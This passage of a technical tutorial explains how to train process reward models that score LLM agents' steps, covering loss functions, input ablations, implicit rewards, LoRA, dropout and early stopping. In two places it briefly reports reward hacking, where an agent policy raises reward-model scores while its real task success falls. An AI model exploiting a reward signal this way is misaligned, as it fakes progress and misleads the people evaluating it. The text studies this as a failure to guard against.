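| You pick up the mug 1. | none | |

The head computes a number at every token, but the loss counts only the step ends:

L = Σᵢ mᵢ · ℓ(rᵢ, yᵢ) / Σᵢ mᵢ

The mask mᵢ is 1 at the last token of a step and 0 everywhere else, yᵢ is the target, and ℓ is the loss for one step. The code Lambert presents gives every position where mᵢ is 0 the label −100, so that the program skips it.

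The score's meaning depends on where the mark is placed. If the mark is at the last token of an action, the hidden state contains nothing from the reply to that action, so the head learns a Q-value. If the mark is at the end of the reply, the head learns the value of the state the action happened to produce.

Scoring all the steps in one pass saves a lot of computation on long attempts. If the instruction takes 500 tokens and each of 20 steps adds 150, one pass processes 3,500 tokens, while a separate pass for each step, with its full history, processes 41,500. A single pass works only if each step adds to the record without changing the earlier text. If the input includes only the two most recent observations, as in Fan and colleagues' set-up for the policy, the earlier text changes and every step needs its own pass.

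A model can output a score at every step and still have uninformative scores at most of them. Jia and colleagues first trained a model only on whether the final answer was correct, using the highest error probability among the steps as the prediction for the whole solution. The model soon gave useful predictions only at the last step and a trivial value at all the earlier ones. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which every step keeps some weight. Training with a target at the end of each step avoids this form of the problem because every score contributes to the loss.

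### What the model reads

Xia and colleagues give their PRM the instruction, the first observation, and each step's reasoning, action and reply from the environment, except the reply to the last action. They train it to predict the value of the state after that reply, so it has to estimate how well an action turns out without seeing the result. Their beam search runs the actions in the environment before scoring them, but the PRM could also score them beforehand.

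The PRM was then retrained with different parts of the input removed or added. The scores below are for Best-of-5 with an 8-billion-parameter policy that had no agent fine-tuning. The last row gives the same policy's score from a single attempt with no reward model.

| Input to the PRM | Overall | ScienceWorld | Jericho | PDDL games | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 | 50.1 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 80.0 |
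| With the last observation | 62.0 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 80.0 |
| Without observations | 61.2 | 43.4 | 23.4 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| Without reasoning | 61.1 | 48.7 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 84.0 |
| Without either | 58.3 | 45.7 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 44.0 |
| No reward model | 52.7 | 48.5 | 22.5 | 37.7 | 52.0 |

Removing either observations or reasoning hardly changes the overall score. The two probably overlap, since an agent's reasoning often restates what it has just read. Adding the last observation raises the score by only half a point, and Xia and colleagues suggest that the PRM may be able to infer an action's consequence by itself.

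The paper concludes that the PRM relies mainly on the actions, and that action-only input would speed it up without much loss. The overall average supports this, but the effect varies widely between tasks. WebShop, which supplied training data and accounts for 200 of the roughly 740 test tasks, scores 62.4 with or without the text besides the actions. Removing that text lowers scores most in Maze, Jericho and the PDDL games, none of which supplied training data. In Maze, the agent goes from solving 20 of 25 mazes to solving 11, two fewer than with no reward model. Maze has only four possible actions, and a move to the left is hard to judge when the input doesn't show where the walls are.

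With only 25 mazes and 20 Jericho games, small differences in those columns mean little. The rise to 88 in Maze without observations is a difference of two mazes, but a fall of nine mazes is harder to attribute to chance. Action-only input therefore seems a poor choice for a PRM meant to work in new environments.

Long attempts may not fit in the model's context window, in which case some of the text has to be left out. Xia and colleagues allow up to 30 turns in most of their environments, and attempts in Jericho and the PDDL games average 20. Llama 3 8B has a context window of 8,192 tokens, which over 30 turns is about 270 tokens per turn, even before counting the instruction. Truncation can also make scores unreliable without raising an error. If a program cuts off the end of the text, the head computes its score from the middle of an earlier observation. If it cuts off the beginning, the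 instruction is lost, and the PRM's input no longer shows whether the task called for the mug or the cup.

A safer rule would keep the instruction and the actions and shorten the rest. Removing all reasoning lowered performance by at most 3.1 points in any environment, while removing all observations lowered it by 6.7 in ScienceWorld and 6.6 in Jericho, so it seems better to cut reasoning first. Whichever rule is chosen, it should be the same in training and in use.

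A scalar head has an advantage over a prompted judge because it reads each attempt separately, so its input does not grow with the number of candidates, N. The judge in Xia and colleagues' tests compared all the candidates in one prompt. At larger N, more of the text exceeded the model's input limit and was lost, which they give as one reason extra candidates helped the judge so little.

### Losses for absolute scores

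Xia and colleagues train their PRM with squared error:

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²

Choudhury uses soft cross-entropy, where pᵢ is the output after a sigmoid:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ [yᵢ · ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − pᵢ)]

"Soft" means the target can be any number from 0 to 1. When the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the loss is the usual one for yes-or-no labels. Lambert describes a common alternative for mathematics, in which the model labels each step "incorrect", "neutral" or "correct". Those three classes suit a line of algebra but cannot represent a 0.70 chance of finishing the task.

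If similar steps have different labels, squared error and soft cross-entropy are both minimized by predicting the average label. PRM training depends on this property, which produces the averaging over lucky and unlucky attempts described earlier.

Squared error works for targets in any range. Cross-entropy needs targets between 0 and 1, so developers must rescale labels outside that range before using it. For example, Choudhury's mixture of a Q-value and a reference policy's advantage can be negative. With equal weights, a Q-value of 0.1 and an advantage of −0.4 give −0.15.

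For a head with a sigmoid, cross-entropy also corrects confident mistakes faster than squared error does. Its gradient with respect to the raw score is p − y, where p is the prediction and y is the target. For half the squared error, the gradient is (p − y) · p · (1 − p). If the model predicts 0.99 for a step whose target is 0, the gradients are 0.99 and about 0.01. Squared error without a sigmoid doesn't have this weakness.

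### Losses for comparisons

A PRM that only has to choose between actions needs their order, not their exact values. The usual ranking loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a positive strength and sets the chance that i beats j to its share of their combined strength. If the strengths are eʳ, then

P(i beats j) = eʳⁱ / (eʳⁱ + eʳʲ) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

and the loss for a pair in which i is better is −ln σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

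Choudhury trained a PRM with a ranking loss on pairs of actions from the same state, using only pairs whose estimated Q-values differed by at least a set margin. He expected comparisons to be easier to learn because it's often easier to tell which of two actions is better than to put a value on one of them. Policies trained with the ranking PRM did about as well as those trained with the PRM that predicts values. But the ranking PRM had far less training data, because every state visited only once had to be discarded, so the experiment doesn't show which loss would do better on equal amounts of data.

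Ranking suits cases where comparisons are more reliable than values, such as a person judging two actions side by side.

### Fitting the change between neighbouring steps

Xi and colleagues keep squared error and add a term for the advantage, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ). The PRM outputs no state values, so they put the previous step's Q-value in place of V(sₜ), as mentioned earlier. That Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

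Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = rₜ₋₁ + E[V(sₜ)]

They assume deterministic transitions (the same action always has the same result), so the expectation covers only one state and drops out. The reward rₜ₋₁ is zero before the last step. This leaves V(sₜ) = Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and therefore

A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The derivation also needs Q-values without a discount. With Mₜ for the PRM's prediction and Q̂ₜ for the target, the complete loss averages these two terms over the training steps:

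L_Q = ½ · (Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)²

L_A = ½ · [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

L = L_Q + β · L_A

β is set to 1. If eₜ = Mₜ − Q̂ₜ is the error at step t, the added term equals ½ · (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)². It penalises errors that change from one step to the next, but not an error that stays constant over the whole attempt, which L_Q penalises instead.

The choice of labels complicates this account. Xi and colleagues compute their targets with the TD formulas from the previous section. When γ = 1, these give Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Âₜ and, for the step before, Q̂ₜ₋₁ = Mₜ₋₁ + λ · Âₜ. Subtracting one from the other gives

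Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁ = (1 − λ) · Âₜ

With λ = 0.95, the added term pulls the difference between neighbouring predictions toward a twentieth of the estimated advantage. In the earlier example, the last two steps had estimated advantages of 0.38 and 0.45, but the targets after a success rose by only 0.02 at each step, from 0.96 to 0.98 to 1.00. On such labels, the term seems mainly to discourage sudden changes in the score rather than fit the advantage. That may still help, because some sudden changes are noise.

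In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model, Xi and colleagues found that removing the term lowered performance under every sampling strategy they tested. In the larger beam search reported earlier, their model scored 76.0 on WebShop and 89.8 on BabyAI, while a model that gives each step the final reward of its attempt scored 54.5 and 89.1. This comparison is less informative about the term because the two models differ in their labels as well as their losses.

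### The losses on three steps

Suppose three steps have targets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Model A predicts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and model B predicts 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Every prediction is off by 0.1, but B is always too low, while A is too high on the first step and too low on the others.

| Loss | Exact predictions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, halved | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Soft cross-entropy | 0.506 | 0.534 | 0.540 |
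| Neighbour term | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Squared error plus neighbour term | 0 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Pairwise ranking | 0.490 | 0.544 | 0.490 |

All the figures are averages over steps or pairs. The numbers represent raw scores for three alternative actions from one state in the ranking row, and consecutive steps in the other rows.

Squared error is the same for both models. Cross-entropy is slightly lower for A, because predicting 0.1 for a target of 0.2 is a larger relative error than predicting 0.3. Cross-entropy doesn't reach zero even for exact predictions, since a target of 0.5 leaves the outcome uncertain. The neighbour term is clearly lower for B. A's predictions rise by 0.1 and 0.4 where the targets rise by 0.3 and 0.4, so the first change is off by 0.2 and the term is ½ · (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.010. B's predictions rise exactly as the targets do, so its term is zero.

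A's score gaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 give ranking losses of 0.644, 0.513 and 0.474, which average 0.544. B gets the same loss as exact predictions. Adding 5 to all of B's scores wouldn't change its loss, because the ranking loss depends only on differences between scores and so doesn't fix their zero point. It doesn't tie the size of the gaps to the targets either. If the better action scores higher in every comparison, multiplying all the scores by 10 lowers the loss further.

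If each training pair compares two actions from the same state, adding a different constant to the scores in each state doesn't change the loss. A score of 4 on a shopping task and 1 on a mug task therefore doesn't show that the shopping task is going better. Even within one attempt, training on this loss doesn't ensure that scores at step 2 and step 5 are comparable. Choosing among candidate actions at the current turn, as Choudhury does, needs only the order within a state. Beam search compares partial attempts in different states, and Best-of-N compares different final states, so both need absolute scores or training pairs that span such states. A developer can also set the zero point after training by fitting the raw scores to known outcomes in each environment.

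Choudhury's InversePRM has nearly the same freedom to shift all its scores by a constant. It applies cross-entropy to σ(Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′)), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, using the expert and policy labels described earlier. Adding a constant c to every Q-value changes the difference by (1 − γ) · c, which is zero when γ = 1.

### Step scores without a scalar head

A language model can also give step scores without a new output layer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. One is the model in training, π_θ, and the other is a fixed reference, π_ref, usually the model it started from. The implicit reward for a complete response y is

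r_θ(y) = β · ln [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here β is a scaling constant. Training fits this number to the final outcome only. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step gets its own share:

rₜ = β · ln [π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.3 to taking the mug and 0.3 to taking the cup, and the trained model assigns them 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 0.05, taking the mug scores 0.05 · ln 2 = 0.035 and taking the cup scores 0.05 · ln ⅓ = −0.055.

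The sum of these step rewards up to step t, called qₜ, plays the part of a Q-value. Yuan and colleagues prove that

qₜ = β · ln E[exp(r_θ(y) / β)]

where the average runs over continuations by the reference model. The proof is short. Averaged over those continuations, the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) equals the same ratio for the text so far, because the reference probabilities of the continuation cancel and π_θ's add up to 1.

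This is an exponential average, which lies between the plain average and the maximum. Yuan and colleagues consider this an advantage because they expect rollout averages to underestimate steps on hard problems and maxima to overestimate them. When β is small, q is close to the maximum. Both Yuan's group and Xia and colleagues use β = 0.05. At that setting, if a fifth of the continuations had an implicit reward of 1 and the rest had 0, q would be 0.92. The formula also describes the reward that the two models imply, so it helps only to the extent that this reward matches the environment's.

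An implicit PRM takes less computation to train than a PRM that needs step labels from rollouts. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, collecting those labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome model, and the implicit PRM still did better than their version of the rollout method. Scoring takes more computation, because two models have to read every attempt. Yuan and colleagues could leave out the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy when they built the PRM from a model that had already gone through preference training.

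Xia and colleagues trained an implicit PRM for agents on 16 complete attempts per task. They used squared error instead of Yuan's cross-entropy so the model could learn from partial credit. In Best-of-5, the explicit PRM, which has a scalar head, scored 61.5 overall and the implicit one scored 54.7. The gap was widest in ScienceWorld, at 50.1 to 35.4, and was only 0.9 points in ToolQuery, at 82.1 to 81.2. With a policy fine-tuned on the three training environments, the two PRMs tied at 94.8 on ALFWorld, and the explicit PRM led by about 5 points on the other two environments.

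The explicit PRM's design and training together worked better than the implicit PRM's, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scalar head. The explicit PRM was trained on step values from tree search, while the implicit one was trained only on final rewards. The learning rates and numbers of training passes also differed.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit reward models more cleanly, training both on the same data, with the same loss and the same starting models. It used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and scored complete chat responses, not agent steps. The implicit models more often did worse than the explicit ones when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, and they often did worse on ordinary test data too. When the test moved from chat to mathematics and code,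 the implicit models did as well or better.

Razin and colleagues trace the implicit model's weakness to its sensitivity to wording. Training a scalar head changes scores mainly through the hidden state, which can be similar for two phrasings of the same idea. Training an implicit model changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one phrasing may leave the score of another unchanged or even lower it. They rule out another suspected cause, that an implicit model has to learn to produce good answers in order to recognise them. In a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but never produced a valid route.

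If this carries over to agents, an implicit PRM trained on "heat mug 1" could misjudge "warm up mug 1" in the same kitchen. The results on mathematics and code give no similar reason to expect it to fall behind in an entirely new environment.

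## Fine-tuning with LoRA and dropout without overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data but stops improving, or gets worse, on new data. PRMs for agents are prone to this even when their training sets look large.

### Why step scores are easy to overfit

The steps of one attempt are near-copies of each other. In the earlier example of a 500-token instruction followed by 20 steps of 150 tokens, the input for step 20 is 3,500 tokens long, and the first 3,350 are the entire input for step 19. The targets are usually close as well. A model therefore learns much less from twenty labelled steps of one attempt than from single steps of twenty different tasks.

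The number of training tasks is often modest. Xia and colleagues built their search trees on 8,488 WebShop tasks, 2,491 ALFWorld tasks and 1,113 ScienceWorld tasks, and all the ALFWorld tasks are variations on six types of chore. Shen and colleagues trained on 35,000 pairs of attempts per environment, each with one attempt by an expert and one by a random agent. ALFWorld has only about 3,300 training games, so they used at least ten pairs per game on average.

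The labels are also noisy, and memorising the noise is especially harmful for a PRM, which should average over similar steps with different outcomes. Suppose ten attempts include the step "take mug 1" and seven of them succeed. A model that treats the ten steps as identical predicts 0.7 for each. But the histories differ slightly, and a large model may find a detail that separates the three failures from the successes, such as a detour to drawer 2. It can then reach zero training error by predicting 1 for the seven successes and 0 for the three failures, but its score for an eleventh attempt will depend on whether the agent opened drawer 2.

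A model can also learn to rely on stock phrases. Shen and colleagues give a sample pair in which the task is to put a hot potato on the dining table. The expert picks up the potato and heats it, while the random agent wanders between closed cabinets and empty drawers. Both records end with the same pointless visit to an empty toaster, but the target is 1.00 in the expert's record and 0.00 in the random agent's. A model has to use earlier steps to tell the records apart, and it can do so from the words "You heat" alone, without checking what the agent heated.

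That shortcut would work on most new heating tasks in ALFWorld, so a test on new tasks might not reveal it. It would fail when an agent heats a cup instead of a mug, and it would be useless in WebShop. Memorised noise, by contrast, makes the model's scores worse even on new tasks in the same environment.

Overfitting does more harm in a larger search, because search selects the highest-scoring candidates, including those the reward model overrates. Xi and colleagues tested an ORM built on a 0.5-billion-parameter model in WebShop. When they expanded beam search from keeping 2 attempts and trying 2 actions to keeping 8 and trying 8, the success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0%. With their own PRM, the same change raised it from 30.5% to 62.5%. They suggest that false positives or reward hacking may explain such declines.

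### How LoRA limits the change

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. One such matrix, W₀, turns an input vector x into W₀x. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, which amounts to adding another matrix of the same size. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W₀ as it is and builds the added matrix from two thin ones:

y = W₀x + (α/r) · B · A · x

If x has k entries and y has d, then A is an r × k matrix and B is a d × r matrix, where r is the rank. The constant α is a scaling factor. Together, A and B form an adapter. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) use such adapters in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* to train both policies and reward models for single-turn text tasks.

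A first reduces x to r numbers, and B then turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 1, every input moves the output along the same line, and A determines only how far and which way. At rank 16, the change combines 16 directions.

For a matrix with 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns, the counts are:

- full fine-tuning: 1,536 × 1,536 = 2,359,296 trainable parameters
- LoRA at rank 16: 16 × (1,536 + 1,536) = 49,152 trainable parameters, about 2%

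Shen and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose hidden state has 1,536 entries. They attach rank-16 adapters to all the model's linear layers, some of which are not square or are larger than 1,536 × 1,536. The adapters have about 18.5 million parameters, or 1.2% of the model.

This saves a lot of memory because the training program stores gradients and optimiser values only for the adapters. Memorising is still possible, since there are more than 500 trainable parameters for each of the 35,000 training pairs.

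B starts at zero and A starts with random values. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradients for the two matrices are

∂L/∂B = (α/r) · g · (Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = (α/r) · Bᵀg · xᵀ

At the first update, the gradient for A is zero because B is zero, but the gradient for B is not, so only B changes. A starts to change at the next update. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn.

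The factor α/r sets how strongly the adapter affects the output, and works roughly like a multiplier on the learning rate. Shen and colleagues use α = 32 and r = 16, for a factor of 2. Gadetsky and colleagues use α = 32 and r = 64 for their mathematics PRM, for a factor of 0.5. Their adapter can move the output in four times as many directions, but the same product BA has a quarter of the effect. Raising the rank without changing α therefore also reduces the factor. Haque and colleagues avoid this by setting α to twice the rank, which keeps the factor at 2 for ranks 8, 16 and 32.

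After training, a developer can add (α/r) · BA to W₀ and store the result as one matrix. The PRM then runs at the same speed as the original model.

Adapters can also fail without an error message. Haque and colleagues found that some implementations marked the adapter's parameters as not trainable when reinforcement learning began. The policy still produced text and the program still computed a loss, but the policy never changed. They fixed this by merging the existing adapter into the base weights and attaching a new one that started at zero. A new adapter also makes the fault easy to spot, because B should be nonzero after a few updates.

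### Training the scalar head in full

The scalar head is better trained directly than through LoRA. Its weights start out random, so it has no pretrained knowledge to protect. LoRA would also increase the number of trainable parameters. For a hidden state of 1,536 entries, the head has 1,536 weights and a bias, while a rank-16 adapter would have 16 × (1,536 + 1) = 24,592 parameters.

Leaving the head at its random starting values would be worse, because the score would depend on an arbitrary direction in the hidden state and the adapters would have to rearrange the hidden states to suit it. Haque and colleagues train the scoring layer in full so that the reward model learns its scalar output properly. Gadetsky and colleagues also fully train their new two-layer network and the new embedding of their marker token.

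A developer who freezes the head by mistake may not notice, because the adapters can still lower the loss by shifting the hidden states. Saving the adapters without the head is easier to notice, because the program will create a new random head when it next loads the model, and the scores will be meaningless.

### Dropout and the penalty it adds

Dropout sets each entry of a layer's input to zero with probability p during training, with a new random draw each time. In a LoRA layer, it normally affects only the adapter's input:

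y = W₀x + (α/r) · B · A · x̃, where x̃ᵢ = mᵢ · xᵢ / (1 − p)

Each mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The original matrix W₀ still receives the complete input, so the zeroed entries affect only the learned change.

Dividing the surviving entries by 1 − p keeps the average input the same, so a developer can switch dropout off after training without adjusting the weights. With p = 0.1, an entry of 2 becomes 2.22 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time, which still averages 2.

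Dropout should be off whenever the PRM scores anything. Otherwise the same step gets a different score each time. Best-of-N would then often pick an attempt whose score was high by chance, and the more attempts there are, the more chance inflates the highest score.

A linear model shows what dropout does to training. Suppose the prediction is ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ and the target is y. With dropout, the prediction becomes

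ỹ = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ · mᵢ / (1 − p)

Its average is ŷ. The variance of each mᵢ is p(1 − p), and the draws are independent, so the variance of the prediction is

Var(ỹ) = Σ wᵢ²xᵢ² · p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The average squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance:

E[(y − ỹ)²] = (y − ŷ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

On average, training with dropout is the same as training without it and adding a penalty on the squares of the terms wᵢxᵢ. Because the terms are squared, the penalty is larger for one large term than for several small ones with the same total.

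Suppose the target for a step is 0.9 and the model has two inputs. One is 1 if the agent holds the object named in the task, and the other is 1 if the phrase "You heat" has appeared. If both are 1 at this step, weights of 0.9 and 0 fit the target exactly, and so do weights of 0.45 and 0.45. With p = 0.5, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1, and we can easily check the penalty by listing the possible dropout draws.

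| Weights | Predictions under dropout | Average squared error | Penalty from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 1.8 half the time, 0 half the time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 1.8 a quarter of the time, 0.9 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Dropout penalises the even split less. With p = 0.1, the factor is 1/9, so the penalties fall to 0.09 and 0.045, but the even split's is still smaller.

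Suppose we move the PRM to an environment where the agent holds the right object but the phrase "You heat" never appears. The evenly split model predicts 0.45, while a model that relied only on the phrase would predict 0 and one that relied only on the object would predict 0.9. Dropout limits the damage from a bad shortcut, but it also weakens a good rule, because the penalty doesn't depend on which input will still be informative in other environments.

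The penalty also pulls predictions toward zero. In this example, which has no bias term, the best evenly split weights give a prediction of 0.85 with p = 0.1 and 0.60 with p = 0.5. A bias term would offset some of this shrinkage, because dropout isn't applied to it. The shrinkage matters little when scores are used to rank two actions, but it matters more when a score is read as a probability.

The formula is exact for dropout placed just before a linear scalar head trained with squared error, as long as the hidden state stays fixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STeCa*, put dropout in that position to reduce overfitting. They trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA to score agent steps, using step scores from rollouts as targets, for three epochs (complete passes through the training data). For dropout inside an adapter, the formula is only a rough guide, because many nonlinear layers lie between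 the dropped entries and the score.

STeCa is a method for training agents to notice a poor step and correct it. Agents trained this way solved 74.3% of ALFWorld's seen tasks and 76.1% of its unseen ones, compared with 60.0% and 67.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on expert attempts. We can learn little about the dropout from these results, because Wang and colleagues scored the steps in that experiment with five rollouts each.

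### Published recipes

Reward models in this literature have very different training settings.

| Work | Starting model | Adapter and other settings | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | LoRA on all linear layers, rank 16, α 32 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 epochs on 35,000 pairs; 2 for WebShop and for all environments combined |
| Xia and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | No weight decay, batches of 96 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 epochs on about 48,000 states |
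| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 0.5 to 8 billion | Extra loss term for neighbouring steps | 10⁻⁶ | At most 5 epochs |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | LoRA on all linear layers, rank 64, α 32, dropout off | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 updates |
| Haque and colleagues, single-turn text | Pythia and SmolLM2, 70 to 410 million | LoRA, with the scoring layer trained in full | 10⁻⁵ | 2 epochs |

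Copying the number of epochs and the learning rate from one project to another doesn't reproduce the same amount of fitting. Xia and colleagues make about 1,000 updates in two epochs because each update uses 96 states. Shen and colleagues use batches of 16 pairs for ALFWorld, so they make about 6,600 updates in three epochs. Both use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but it applies to the adapters in one project and to a different, much larger model in the other.

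Xi and colleagues train for more epochs, but their lower learning rate partly offsets this. Recomputing the targets during training also makes the model less likely to memorise a fixed set of numbers.

Weight decay, which Xia and colleagues set to zero, shrinks weights a little at every update. With LoRA, it shrinks A and B, which brings the model back toward the original, but in full fine-tuning it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their starting values. Weight decay doesn't depend on the inputs, whereas the dropout penalty is largest for weights whose inputs are large.

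Gadetsky and colleagues use dropout of 0.1, but in a separate network that helps estimate gradients during training and is not used for scoring. Copying that rate into a PRM recipe would misread their method.

### Does less overfitting mean better transfer?

LoRA and dropout can make a model fit its training data less closely. This may improve its scores on new tasks in the same environment, in a different environment, or in both, but it may also improve neither.

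One reason to use LoRA is to limit forgetting. Fine-tuning can damage knowledge that a model already had, and a PRM needs that knowledge in a new environment. For example, it may have to recognise that "warm up" means "heat", although its training data never used the phrase. Shen and colleagues chose LoRA for this reason and to save computation. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two reasons for training an agent's policy with rank-32 adapters. It cites Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that low-rank adaptation causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

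Less forgetting should help with transfer, but it clearly isn't enough. Shen and colleagues found that prediction error rose by 138% on average when models trained on one environment were tested in the others. They attribute this to overfitting on surface patterns specific to each environment. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* likewise describes domain-specific reward models as often failing to transfer to other tasks or environments.

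A low LoRA rank limits how complicated a change fine-tuning can make, but the model can still learn to rely on stock phrases. A rule like "the words 'You heat' mean success" is simple, and the model may need to change its hidden state in only one or two directions to apply it.

Shen and colleagues trained all six of their models with LoRA, so their results can't show whether full fine-tuning would have done better or worse. Comparing them with Xia and colleagues' PRM doesn't help much. Xia and colleagues don't list LoRA among their settings, and their PRM improved the agent's results in most environments absent from its training. But that PRM is also five times as large, it was trained on tree-search values rather than expert and random attempts, and it was tested on the agent's success rather than prediction error. Any of these could explain the contrast in results.

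A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning would use the same starting model, labels and training tasks, and tune the learning rate separately for each method. It would measure error on the training tasks, on new tasks in the same environments, and in an environment left out of training. If LoRA raised the training error from 0.05 to 0.10 but left the error in the new environment at 0.40, it would have reduced the fit without improving transfer. If the error in the new environment instead fell to 0.30, and fell again with other random seeds and other environments left out, there would be good reason to credit LoRA with the better transfer.

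The same test would work for dropout rates, which vary in practice. Wang and colleagues use dropout in a step scorer for agents, while Gadetsky and colleagues turn it off in a PRM for mathematics. Haque and colleagues also set it to zero in the policy's adapter during reinforcement learning. LoRA is worth using for the memory it saves, whatever its effect on transfer. Dropout doesn't save memory, so a developer should keep it only if it lowers the error on held-out data.

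### Stopping early

In early stopping, the developer sets some tasks aside, checks the model's error on them at regular intervals during training, and keeps the version with the lowest error. All the steps of a task have to go on the same side of the split, since held-out steps that nearly copy training steps would make the measured error too low.

This works well against memorised noise. If the model has learned that a detour to drawer 2 means failure, its error on the held-out tasks will rise, because the detour doesn't predict failure there.

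A model's reliance on stock phrases is harder to detect. Mehta and colleagues note that held-out tasks from the same environment share its tool descriptions, task templates and grading rules, so a model that exploits those features can do well on them too. After training on 363 office and tool-use tasks, their agent's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out tasks from the same collection, but by only 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points on five outside benchmarks. The 17.5-point gain would therefore have been a misleading forecast for other environments, although the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

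The error in an environment that supplied no training data is a better signal for when to stop training a PRM meant to work in new environments. Someone with data from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld could train on two of them and use the third to decide when to stop. This leaves one environment out of training, which is a large loss when there are only three. That environment also stops being a fair final test, because the developer has used it to choose the model. For this reason, Mehta and colleagues did not use results on any of their five outside benchmarks to choose training settings or decide when to stop.

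A simpler precaution is to set a small number of epochs in advance. Haque and colleagues train their reward models for only two epochs to reduce the risk of what they call brittle reward patterns. This needs no held-out data, but the right number of epochs depends on the batch size, the learning rate and how many near-duplicates the data contains.

When a policy trains on the PRM's scores, the developer can't use those scores to decide when to stop. In the reward-hacking run described earlier, the scores from Choudhury's PRM kept rising, even on validation data, while the policy's actual success rate began to fall after 400 training steps. His method therefore keeps the policy that does best on validation tasks, which requires running those tasks to the end.

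Gadetsky and colleagues had a related problem when training their PRM without labels. Their training objective includes a bonus for entropy, which is high when the PRM spreads its probability over several possible positions for the first error. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the PRM became almost certain of its answers by step 400. It also reached the highest training scores, which they treat as a possible sign of overfitting to quirks of the scoring function. With a weight of 9, it stayed nearly undecided between the positions, and they settled on 3. PRMs trained on averaged rollouts already have some protection against overconfidence, since a target of 0.7 penalises a prediction of 1.

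### More data and more varied data

The evidence that more data helps is clearer than the evidence for dropout. Xia and colleagues trained their PRM on different numbers of states and measured the agent's average score over nine tasks with Best-of-5. A PRM trained on about 4,000 states raised the score from 52.7 to 57.6, and one trained on the full set of about 48,000 raised it to 61.5.

The smallest set gave more than half of the total gain. After that, each doubling of the number of states added about 1.1 points, with no sign of levelling off. If the trend continued, another 1.1 points would take 48,000 more states, and the next 1.1 would take a further 96,000.

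The curve doesn't show whether to add more tasks or more states per task. A random sample of 4,000 states covers fewer tasks than the full set and has fewer states from each task. Since steps from one attempt are similar, the additional tasks probably account for most of the gain. A developer could check this by training one model on 4,000 states from 4,000 tasks and another on 4,000 states from 1,000 tasks.

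Xia and colleagues also trained a separate PRM on each of WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The PRM trained on all three environments did better than every single-environment PRM on most of the nine tasks. They take this as evidence that task variety matters, although the combined PRM also had more training data. Its training mixture was unbalanced, with WebShop supplying 70% of the tasks.

The PRM trained only on ALFWorld was comparatively weak. Xia and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward made its labels less informative. ScienceWorld had fewer than half as many tasks as ALFWorld, so the number of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

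Adding training environments can also make a PRM worse in an environment it was already trained on. Shen and colleagues compared models each trained on one environment with a model trained on all five, using a measure of prediction error called EPIC distance. Training on all five lowered the error in three environments and raised it in two.

| Environment | Trained on this environment only | Trained on all five |
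|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.305 | 0.283 |
| TextWorld | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| WebShop | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.472 | 0.489 |

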